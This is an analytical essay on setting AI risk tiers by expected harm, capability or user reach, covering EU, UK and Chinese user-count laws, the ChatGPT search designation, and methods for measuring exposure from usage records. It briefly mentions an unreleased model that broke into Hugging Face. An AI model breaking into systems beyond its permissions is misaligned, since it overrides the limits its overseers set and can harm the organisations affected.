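Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe capability scores in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* as inputs to a risk model that should output a likelihood and an amount of harm. Their colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, have built such models for cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that every step of an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*.

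Murray and colleagues first estimate these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then judge how far a model with a given test score would change each one. Each estimate has a most likely value and a range, and a computer repeatedly draws values from the ranges to produce a spread of possible totals. The result can support a statement such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year". They also intend the method to cover weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but do not claim that it works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption.

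For harm that arises in ordinary use, the calculation can start from users instead of attackers:

expected harm = the sum, over all kinds of hazard, of (users × hazardous situations per user × chance of failure in each × harm per failure)

Suppose, in another invented example, that 200 million people use a model and each asks it twice a year whether two medicines are safe to take together. One answer in 1,000 is dangerous, and one dangerous answer in 10,000 puts somebody in hospital. This hazard contributes 200 million × 2 × 0.001 × 0.0001, or 40 hospital admissions a year. Doubling either the number of users or the failure rate doubles that figure.

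The first two factors give how many demands the model receives each year, and the third corresponds to a probability of failure on demand (PFD). Accidents in King's high-demand example levelled off, but a chat model can repeat the same wrong answer to thousands of people until somebody corrects it, so the total keeps rising.

A limit on total risk has to account for how many hazards the total includes. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US rocket launches, which once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. A single limit of 100 in a million for all three later replaced them, which left the overall allowance about the same.

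In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) likewise want thresholds to reflect capabilities, the context of deployment and the likelihood of different outcomes. They would also count small harms that compound. The formula counts these, but it treats scattered and concentrated harms alike. One fault that injures 1,000 people in a day adds as much to the total as 1,000 unrelated faults that injure one person each.

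### Two invented models

The next example, which uses invented figures, shows how much depends on that equal treatment. Model A is above a capability threshold and has a few vetted users, while model B is below every threshold and has a billion users.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000, all vetted | 1 billion |
| Risk in a year | 1 in 100,000 chance of an event that kills 10,000 people | One excess death per 10 million users |
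| Expected deaths a year | 0.1 | 100 |
| Expected total if each event counts as the square of its death toll | 1,000 | 100 |

B has a thousand times as many expected deaths as A, but a capability framework would put only A in a higher tier. Squaring the death toll of each event makes A rank as worse. A's catastrophe then counts as 10,000², or 100 million, which comes to 1,000 when multiplied by its 1 in 100,000 chance. B's deaths are separate events that count as one each, so its total is still 100.

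Squaring is a strong assumption because it makes each death in A's catastrophe count 10,000 times as much as a death caused by B. A milder weighting would also reverse the order, but only if each death in the catastrophe still counted more than 1,000 times as much.

The ranking also depends on A's probability of catastrophe. If all deaths count equally, A is worse only when its yearly chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 in 100. If death tolls are squared, A is worse whenever that chance exceeds 1 in a million. Within this wide range, better evidence about the probability would not settle which model is worse, because people would still have to decide how averse they are to catastrophe.

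There are two reasons for some aversion to large disasters. A developer can correct model B after the first deaths, whereas model A's catastrophe happens all at once. A disaster that kills 10,000 people may also overwhelm hospitals, wreck an economy or start a war. But analysts could add those effects to the harm directly. The deaths themselves would then need less extra weight, because it makes no difference to the person who dies how many others die in the same event.

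Existing limits in other industries would also favour B, without any squaring. According to Koessler and colleagues, many regulators accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for an individual. Each of B's users faces a risk of one in ten million, so B passes. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the most permissive limit in a survey they cite is one in a million years. A's catastrophe would kill ten times as many people and is ten times as likely, so A fails. Neither limit adds up deaths that occur separately, so both miss B's 100 deaths a year, which an expected-harm term would count.

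In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) use the work of Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, to answer the question of who should choose the weight. Starr thought that in a democracy technical experts should estimate risks and the public should decide what level of risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now do both, without stating quantified tolerances. Koessler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. They encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds but regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define them.

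A regulator could also judge A and B by separate limits. Touzet and colleagues reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine fixed requirements for unacceptable events with estimates of the wider risk. In the example, a capability threshold would catch A and a limit on expected harm would catch B. This avoids having to agree on how many separate deaths equal one catastrophe, though someone would still have to set both limits.

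### False precision

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that the risk of a general-purpose model is "intractable" to evaluate unless somebody defines where and how it will operate. A driving system that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets, so its engineers first describe the conditions it is designed for. General-purpose models have no such description. Khlaaf would require a separate assessment for each intended use, with every hazard rated by severity and frequency. Even then, estimating frequency is an open problem, because a model's designer determines how it learns but not what it learns.

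Her criticism applies to capability tiers too. She and Myers West argue that general tests of ability cannot establish that a model is safe for a particular job. They compare this to aviation, which has no standard assessment for "generic" vehicles.

The formula can accommodate part of Khlaaf's remedy, since it already adds up hazards one kind at a time. The list of hazards for an open-ended model will never be complete, but if ten well-studied hazards together already exceed the limit, the missing ones can only increase the total. A low partial sum does not show that the model is safe. An incomplete estimate could therefore move a model into a higher tier but should not be used to keep it out of one.

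A rough risk estimate cannot separate two models with similar totals, but it can separate models whose totals differ a thousandfold. In the medicines example, suppose the user count is accurate but each of the other three factors could be three times too high or too low. If all three errors point the same way, the total is wrong by a factor of 27. If they are independent, the typical combined error is a factor of about seven, so the 40 admissions might really be 6 or 270. Wisakanto and colleagues, whose method Murray and colleagues summarise, sort risks into bands that span orders of magnitude, which suits estimates this rough.

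The risk of rare catastrophes is harder to estimate because early estimates must rely heavily on expert opinion, as *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out. Raman and colleagues expect calculations for rare or novel disasters to produce a very broad range of plausible values, with no clear cutoff. They recommend wide safety margins and "good, not perfect" thresholds. They also observe that capability thresholds involve judgements about tolerable risk too, though these are less explicit.

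When estimates are uncertain, companies can also choose numbers that suit them. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the results, or that a different assessor estimates each step of a scenario. For a biological attack, one person might estimate the chance of acquiring a pathogen and another the chance of releasing it, so that neither can easily skew the overall estimate.

### Popular products and their benefits

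A tier based on total harm can seem to penalise a model for being popular. Suppose a model with 100 million users causes one serious injury a year for every 10 million users, and a less safe rival with a million users causes one for every million. The popular model causes ten injuries a year and the rival causes one, so the safer model goes in the higher tier. If the extra duties drive users to the rival, every 10 million who switch will add nine injuries a year.

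The best reply is to limit the harm per use as well as the total. The careless rival would fail the per-use limit whatever its size, and only large services would have to meet the limit on total harm. Duties can also vary with the size of the company. A $10 million annual monitoring team costs the popular service 10 cents per user and the small one $10. Counting the people exposed has a precedent in medicine. Raman and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration considers the number of patients exposed, along with the chances of malfunction and harm, when it evaluates the safety of medical devices in clinical trials.

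Some developers would object that a general-purpose model is like electricity, and that its maker can't be responsible for everything people do with it. Koessler and colleagues accept that regulators must specify which effects count. One option they describe is to count harm to users and harm by malicious users, but not harm to workers displaced by AI. They see a stronger case for risk thresholds when no other company stands between the developer and the harm, as when a developer runs its own chat service.

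A related objection is that benefits grow with use too. If every user of model B gains more than they risk, the benefits outweigh the risks at any scale, and it is hard to see why a billion users should call for more caution than a million. Koessler and colleagues would let regulators set a more permissive threshold for more beneficial activities. Maritime regulators have done something like this, using company revenue to estimate how much benefit justifies the risk of one death. For AI, revenue would miss many benefits, such as advances in basic science.

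A tier mainly decides which safeguards a developer must provide, and the case for a safeguard gets stronger as more people use the model. Suppose a fix costs $20 million a year and prevents one death for every 10 million users. It costs $20 million per life saved with 10 million users, but only $200,000 with a billion. Companies in many industries must already reduce risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under that rule, the larger service may have to install the fix while the smaller one does not, even if the model does far more good than harm. It also matters that the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit, particularly when they have never used the model.

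### Tiers that change after release

A model's estimated risk can rise after release because more people use it or because they find new uses for it. Its tier can then change too, although developers would prefer to know their duties before launch. Shevlane and colleagues already expect evaluation to continue after release, since no developer can fully anticipate how a model will behave in a complex environment. They recommend that developers widen access gradually as evidence of safety accumulates. Touzet and colleagues similarly want risk models to be revised to reflect incidents and new tests. A changing tier can also reward improvement. If the developer of model B halves its failure rate, the estimated harm halves too, even though the model's abilities are the same.

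The objection is stronger for models with published weights. Raman and colleagues note that a provider can quickly withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The developer would also struggle to count the users. It would have to set the tier before release and assume wide use, much as an ISO 26262 analyst assumes that every vehicle carries the part.

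## The case for rules triggered by reach

Lawmakers could also leave the capability tiers as they are and deal with mass use through separate rules for products. A chat service or companion app would take on extra duties once its reach (the number of people or businesses the law counts as users) passed a set figure. Supporters can cite the theory that harm depends on where and how people use a model, and the precedent of several laws on online services that already count users.

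### Safety outside the model

In Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the setting in which people use it. A phishing email, for example, is an ordinary email that urges the recipient to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Disinformation raises the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content on social media did 50 times as much to increase vaccine hesitancy as false content. A propagandist could therefore use a model that never states a falsehood and add the misleading context separately.

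They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked websites. They would also require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. A host can review hundreds of queries from one account after the fact, which is much easier than judging each query as it arrives.

This argument supports rules for products better than it supports rules triggered by reach. It mainly concerns misuse and does not depend on how many customers a host has. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice, the harm that most clearly grows with use, and accept that studying models makes sense there. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, holds that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements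 either way do not help. In the medicines example from the previous section, the model largely determines the error rate, but not how many people act on an error.

Weidinger and colleagues offer a way to divide the work in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They propose three layers of evaluation:

- capability evaluation, which tests the model in isolation, for instance for factual errors;
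- human interaction evaluation, which examines what happens when particular people use it for particular purposes;
- systemic impact evaluation, which looks at effects on society, institutions, the economy and the environment.

Misinformation has to be evaluated at all three layers. Testers can count a model's false statements in a laboratory and ask volunteers whether they believe them. But the last layer includes effects that emerge only at scale, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives political polarisation and changes in trust in public media as examples. Nobody can measure these effects until a large part of the public uses the product, which is a better reason to attach duties to reach than anything in the phishing example.

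### Laws that count users

Four laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China already use such numbers, with very different thresholds.

| Law | Number | Who counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 businesses; no figure for end users | Registered business users established in the EU; registered end users |
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million a month | For a search engine, people in the EU who submit a query and see indexed information |
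| UK Online Safety Act, Category 1 | Over 34 million a month, or over 7 million with more functions | UK users of the part of a service where users encounter each other's content |
| UK Online Safety Act, Category 2A | Over 7 million a month | UK users who encounter search results |
| China's measures on human-like AI services | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active | Registered or active users of the service |

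Only the AI Act counts the users of a model rather than of a service. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, rights or society, and it must be able to spread at scale. Reach is therefore part of the definition, but it cannot replace capability. Models are also usually classed as posing systemic risk because of their capabilities, which the Act presumes to be high-impact when developers use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model.

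Under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can also designate an individual model as having systemic risk if it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those captured by the set threshold". Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's tools, autonomy, benchmark results and number of registered end users. Another criterion is a high impact on the internal market due to reach, which the Commission must presume once a developer has made the model available to "at least 10 000 registered business users established in the Union". A model that passes this number meets that one criterion, but the Commission still has to decide whether to designate it. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

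The voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Its Safety and Security chapter lists the numbers of business users and end users among possible sources of systemic risk, and it counts people who use the model inside another company's product. The Code sets no threshold for these numbers. The developer weighs them once its model is already in the class, much as Google weighs the scope of a deployment.

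The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services such as social networks and search engines. Its strictest tier applies to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population (Article 33, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). The General Court of the European Union's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025) lists the obligations that come with being designated to this tier. A provider must assess the systemic risks of its service and may have to change the service's design to reduce them. It must also pay for an independent audit, give researchers access to some of its data, set up an internal compliance function, publish transparency reports and pay the Commission a supervisory fee.

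Amazon had sued to escape these duties, arguing that an online shop does not cause systemic risks. It did not dispute its number of users. The court accepted that the duties restrict a company's freedom to do business but upheld the designation. A service of the right kind therefore falls into the tier if it has enough users, even if the provider argues that its line of business is harmless.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

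On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot in that class, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* lists effects on minors, elections, public security and users' physical and mental well-being among the risks OpenAI must assess.

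The count behind the designation includes only active recipients of the search engine. Article 3(q), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, defines an active recipient as someone who "has submitted a query" and been shown indexed information. One search in a month is enough, but people who talk to ChatGPT every day without triggering a web search are not counted. Prighter's *Recital 77* adds that providers should, where possible, count a person who uses both the website and the app only once, and need not track individuals to do so. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports an average of 185.6 million active recipients a month for the six months to 30 September 2026, and warns against using the figure for any other purpose.

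Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that it covers the search function but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, agree that only some of ChatGPT's users use search and that the status of the chat function is unsettled. But they point out that OpenAI must also assess risks from systems related to its search service, and think there is a case for treating the chat function as one of them. The Commission's announcement says that it can investigate "where applicable, any related system", which allows their reading.

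Before the decision, *Between Search and Platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argued that ChatGPT is a platform as well as a search engine, because it stores what users type in and the custom versions of ChatGPT they build. The platform label would have had a drawback for regulators because, according to Stan, it would have given OpenAI a shield against liability.

British regulators have made this distinction more explicitly. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* puts ChatGPT Search in Category 2A of the Online Safety Act, alongside Google Search and Bing. In a footnote, Ofcom says this is not a finding that the extra duties apply to the rest of the chatbot, where answers are not search content. If someone asks ChatGPT whether two medicines are safe together and it answers without searching, the answer may therefore fall outside the British duties, and perhaps the European ones,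 however many people ask the question.

### Numbers combined with functions

The UK's categories combine user thresholds with features of the service. The UK Government's *The Online Safety Act 2023 (Category 1, Category 2A and Category 2B)* (2025) regulations put a service in Category 1 if it has more than 34 million monthly users and a content recommender, a system that uses algorithms to affect which posts people see. If users can also forward or share posts, 7 million is enough. Category 2B requires more than 3 million users and private messaging. A service with more ways to spread content therefore needs fewer users to reach Category 1, much as a hazard that is harder to control needs less exposure to reach the same level in the ISO 26262 table.

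An active user is anyone in the UK who has accessed the relevant part of the service, however briefly, or, for a search engine, encountered its results. The regulator, Ofcom, averages monthly user numbers over six months and can demand these numbers from companies instead of relying on what they publish. Categorised services have extra duties that vary by category and cover matters such as transparency, users' control over what they see, and fraudulent advertising.

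China's rules start from the type of product. The Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services came into force on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that a provider must carry out a safety assessment and send it to the provincial internet regulator before launching a human-like service, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. A provider can therefore reach the first threshold through people who signed up once and never came back. The draft had further triggers, including new technology that significantly changed the service, according to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*.

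The lower Chinese threshold is 450 times smaller than the European one, even though China has about three times as many people. But crossing the European threshold triggers audits, data access and a supervisory fee, which would be a heavy burden for a small firm, while crossing the Chinese one means repeating a check that the provider already had to pass at launch.

### What a user count misses

A count of users doesn't measure how much they use a service or what for. Suppose 50 million Europeans each make a single one-minute search on one service every month, and 40 million talk to a companion app for half an hour a day. The app accounts for about 700 times as many hours, but only the search service reaches the threshold of 45 million users. User counts are even less informative for agents, since one customer may run a thousand copies at once. Recital 77 lets providers exclude automated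 users from their totals where they can.

Supporters can answer that the threshold only decides who has to investigate. Once a service is above it, the provider's risk assessment can examine heavy use, vulnerable users and dangerous topics in whatever unit suits the hazard. That answers the complaint about the search service, which faces some unnecessary paperwork, but not the one about the companion app, whose provider never has to investigate. A lower threshold for products that people use intensely would cover the app, and China's rules show that lawmakers can write one.

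A model can also reach far more people than any single service built on it. If a thousand apps with 100,000 users each run on one model, a single fault in the model can affect 100 million people. Yet no app comes near the DSA's threshold, and the AI Act's presumption about reach does not apply either, because it requires 10,000 business users and the model has only a thousand. The Commission could still consider end users under Annex XIII, but only if it counts the apps' customers as the model's own registered users, which the wording does not settle.

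Users of models with published weights are even harder to count, since nobody has to register to run a downloaded copy. The duty on hosts that Narayanan and Kapoor propose would cover part of this gap by making each company that offers the model to the public responsible for its own service, but it would not cover private copies. This matters less for harms that come from mass use, because an open model that reaches tens of millions of people probably does so largely through a few big hosts. It matters a great deal for misuse by a single skilled person, but a rule triggered by reach is the wrong way to address that risk anyway.

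The best-supported objection to rules triggered by reach is that their duties take effect late. OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT search in the EU show how long the delay can be.

| Published figure | Average monthly users | Share of the 45 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| As of October 2024 | 11.2 million | 25% |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million | 92% |
| Published October 2025 | 120.4 million | 268% |
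| Six months to March 2026 | 159.1 million | 354% |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million | 412% |

The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reported the first two figures, and Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* reported the third. The designation came ten months after the third figure, and the added duties begin more than fourteen months after that figure. Part of the delay came from deciding whether a chatbot legally counts as a search engine, which should take less time next time. Averaging also adds to the delay. A new service that gains 10 million users a month has 60 million in its sixth month, but its six-month average is only 35 million, which is still below the threshold.

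Some of ChatGPT's growth may also reflect a change in the product. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI has fully integrated search into ChatGPT, so people who once only chatted may now trigger searches and be counted. A company can therefore cross a legal threshold by changing its product, even if it gains no new customers.

Lawmakers have partial remedies for lateness. Ofcom keeps a list of "emerging" services that have at least 75% of the users needed for Category 1 and the relevant functions. Their providers have no extra duties yet but know which ones to expect. China requires an assessment before launch as well as after growth. The DSA's general obligations applied to ChatGPT's search function before the designation. The DSA also requires a service already in the top tier to assess a new feature in advance if it is likely to have a critical effect on the risks. OpenAI's next model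 will be added to a service that already has its users, so most of the delay happens only once for an established product.

A subtler weakness is that the European tier has a single step. A service with 450 million users would be in the same class as one with 45 million, whereas a safety integrity level can rise with demand. A safety integrity level also caps the failure rate, but none of the duties that the General Court of the European Union lists limits the number of harmed users. A company that crosses the threshold must look for harm, reduce it and submit to outside checks. These duties are less demanding than a limit on expected harm and easier to enforce, because an auditor can verify that an assessment took place even when nobody knows the true failure rate.

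Reach rules also leave out small services that do serious damage. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* notes that the UK thresholds put "small but risky" platforms outside Category 1. In AI, the extreme case is a model with no customers, like the unreleased one that broke into Hugging Face. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) complains that many proposed policies fail to confront the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful AI safely. A rule that applies only once a model has many users is open to the same criticism if it is the only rule. But its supporters can keep capability thresholds for catastrophes and use reach for harms that accumulate across ordinary users.

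### Where the three views part

Whether that division of labour is a good one depends on three factual questions.

Setting tiers by estimated risk requires both an exposure rate and a failure rate, and it is unclear whether anyone can estimate exposure to an open-ended model. If usage records and pre-release tests can supply both rates to within about a factor of ten, a regulator could set a limit on harm itself. Otherwise, a count of users looks more attractive because it requires neither rate.

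If widely used models that fall short of every capability threshold do little damage, or no more than the search engines and websites they replace, developers can reasonably leave everyday harm to their usage policies. Evidence that such models cause many deaths, injuries or abuses would favour binding rules, whether based on risk or on reach.

Capability tiers and separate reach rules can work side by side only if the risk of catastrophe depends mostly on what a model can do. If the chance of a catastrophe keeps rising as more people use a model or more copies of it run, then the tiers for severe harm should also account for the amount of use. Separate rules for popular products would leave that added risk uncounted.

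## Estimating exposure from records of use

Once a model is in use, its developer has records of what people ask it to do. A regulator who wanted to limit expected harm would need to use those records to estimate the number of hazardous situations to within about a factor of ten. Software engineers in the telephone industry worked on a simpler version of this problem in the early 1990s.

### Operational profiles

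Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described how to quantify how customers will use a system, so that a company can focus development and testing where the use is. The result is an operational profile, a complete list of operations and their probabilities. StickyMinds' *more reliable software faster and cheaper* defines an operation as a major task that returns control to the system when complete. Slides by Musa (1999) give an example profile for a telephone system, which assigns a probability of 0.18 to an answered voice call without a pager, 0.17 to an unanswered one, 0.15 to a fax call, and so on, with all the probabilities adding up to 1.

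An engineer can predict failures by multiplying the probability of each operation by its failure rate. If the system handles 100,000 operations a day, 15% of them are fax calls, and one fax call in 1,000 fails, customers will lose 100,000 × 0.15 × 0.001, or 15 faxes a day. The expected-harm formula for AI models works the same way, with an added factor for the harm each failure does.

A telephone system has a complete list of operations because programmers had to write each one. A chat model accepts any text, so whoever sorts the conversations afterwards decides what counts as one use. A question about mixing two medicines could go under health advice, factual search or, if the user pastes in a leaflet in another language, translation.

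The share of messages devoted to each kind of use also changes over time. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that writing fell from 36% of messages to 24% in the year to July 2025, while information-seeking rose from 14% to 24%. Requests for images and other media spiked in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image-generation features.

A risk limit, though, requires only a frequency for each hazard that analysts have identified, not a complete profile. Changes like these are small compared with a factor of ten. Uses that nobody has thought to look for are a more serious gap.

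### What to count

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, up from 1 billion two months earlier, according to the OpenAI product lead interviewed by Kantrowitz in *OpenAI: ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google's*. Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026) reported in October that Google's Gemini app had reached 1 billion users. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI counts weekly users and its rivals count monthly users, as TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* points out. Someone who opens an app once a month appears in every monthly count but in only about one weekly count in four. Chatterji and colleagues say the number of accounts probably exceeds the number of people, since one person may have two accounts or clear their browser's cookies.

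These figures also describe a service, whereas capability tiers apply to models. More than 100 million customers pay for ChatGPT, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). In August, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*, free accounts got GPT-5.6 Luna by default while Plus and Pro subscribers had GPT-5.6 Sol, so neither model served all of ChatGPT's users.

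The number of messages is a closer measure of demands than the number of users. In July 2025, 700 million people sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. But the count depends heavily on which messages qualify, as estimates of ChatGPT's search volume show. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* describes an estimate by the analytics firm Ahrefs that ChatGPT's search volume is 12% of Google's, based on 2.5 billion prompts a day, 65% of which Ahrefs judged to be search-like. If only the 24% of messages that Chatterji and colleagues class as information-seeking counted, the same prompts would come to about 4% of Google's volume. OpenAI's figure for late 2026 is 20%, which includes every question that sends ChatGPT to the web.

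The number of tokens (word fragments) that a model reads and writes can grow much faster than its number of users. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ yatırımları meyve verdi* reported in July 2026 that Google's models processed 22 billion tokens a minute through its application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software send requests to a model. By October the figure was 32 billion, according to ETV Bharat's *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ* (2026). API token use rose 45% in a quarter, while the Gemini app's users grew by about 5% from the 950 million given in The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger* (2026). But token counts are a poor guide to hazard, because a dangerous answer about medicines may take 20 tokens and a harmless summary of a long report 50,000.

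Hours are a suitable measure of exposure to hazards that can arise at any moment while an agent is running, much as IEC 61508 measures continuous protection in hours. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, now average 20 hours a week on it. But one person may run several agents at once, so hours of human use can understate the hours that agents work.

For agents that act on the world, the natural unit is the action, but a random sample of actions can make jobs that take few actions look rare. If 1,000 coding jobs take 99 actions each and 1,000 payment jobs take one action each, payments make up half of the jobs but only 1% of the actions.

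The right denominator is therefore the one closest to the demand, such as the number of payments sent or of questions about medicines. Developers can count these only if they know what each conversation or action is about.

### How machines classify private conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic both use models to read conversations so that their staff mostly don't have to. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system, which finds patterns in conversations with its model Claude without a fixed list of topics.

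1. A model reads each conversation and notes a few attributes, such as the language and the task, leaving out private details.
2. Software converts each task description into a list of numbers, so that similar tasks have similar numbers, and groups neighbouring ones into clusters.
3. Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or too few conversations.
4. A model reads samples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
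5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, which analysts can browse from broad categories down to narrow ones.

In a sample of a million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at just over 10%. Clio helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, a pattern that was not visible in any single conversation. Its main advantage for safety is that analysts can use it to discover hazards they had not thought to look for.

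To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had it sort 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is accurate enough to estimate the share of conversations about coding or education, but a 6% error rate is too high to give a useful estimate of a hazard that occurs in one conversation in 10,000.

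The privacy rules also limit how rare a use Clio can report. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of extracting private information from Clio's output despite its protections, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum cluster size. With that minimum, Clio would not report any use rarer than one in 20,000 in a sample of a million conversations. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a run at about $49 for 100,000 conversations. At that price, a run of 100 million would cost about $49,000 and lower the limit to one in two million. Clio might still absorb a rare hazard into a larger cluster.

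Chatterji and colleagues, who include OpenAI staff and academic economists, used fixed lists of categories instead. They sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. After a program removed identifying details, a model labeled each message, using up to ten earlier ones as context. The researchers saw only the labels. Practical guidance made up about 29% of messages, information-seeking 24%, writing 24%, computer programming 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%.

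ChatGPT received about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so a share as small as 1.9% comes to roughly 50 million messages a day. A developer can use this figure as an estimate of one kind of exposure, even if the share is wrong by half.

Chatterji and colleagues' sample is better suited to economics than to safety because it excludes people who gave their age as under 18, users who had opted out of training, deleted conversations, and accounts that OpenAI had banned. A safety estimate would have to include these groups, since teenagers may be among the users most at risk and banned accounts probably contain much of the deliberate misuse.

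Agents need a different approach because their actions are what matter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running code or sending a message) made through its public API. Claude rated the risk and autonomy of each call from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores over clusters of similar actions. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to have a human involved, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

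The last two figures resemble controllability in ISO 26262, since they indicate whether somebody could avert the harm. But Anthropic checked manually and found that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the 73% is an upper bound. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. If complex tasks are more dangerous, multiplying the average risk by the average level of oversight would understate the danger.

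| Study | Sample | Method | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | 1 million Claude conversations, without business or API customers | Clusters found by machine | Artificial conversations with known topics |
| Chatterji and colleagues | About 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, one message from each | Fixed categories | Human labels on a public set of conversations |
| Anthropic | 998,481 API tool calls, plus 500,000 Claude Code sessions | Ratings by Claude, then clusters | Internal data where possible |

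The newer Anthropic analysis that gave the figure of 20 hours a week covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It adds data on one product but doesn't widen the range of uses covered.

### Counting rare events

The method becomes fragile when the hazard is rare, as it is in OpenAI's estimates of mental-health emergencies among its users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier reads the conversations of a million users and flags 1,500 of them, or 0.15%. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of everyone else it correctly leaves alone, is 99.9%. The flags include both true cases and false alarms:

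flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Prevalence here is the share of users who really are in the situation. Solving for it gives a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect screening tests:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is (0.0015 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1), or about 0.06%. Only about 500 of the 1,500 flagged users are true cases. The other 1,000 are false alarms, and the classifier missed about 125 other true cases.

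| Specificity | Corrected prevalence | True cases among the 1,500 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.19% | 1,500 |
| 99.95% | 0.13% | about 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.06% | about 500 |
| 99.85% | 0 | none |

Lowering specificity by 0.15 percentage points reduces the estimate from 0.19% to zero. Sensitivity affects the estimate much less. With specificity at 99.9%, lowering sensitivity from 80% to 60% raises the estimate only from 0.06% to 0.08%.

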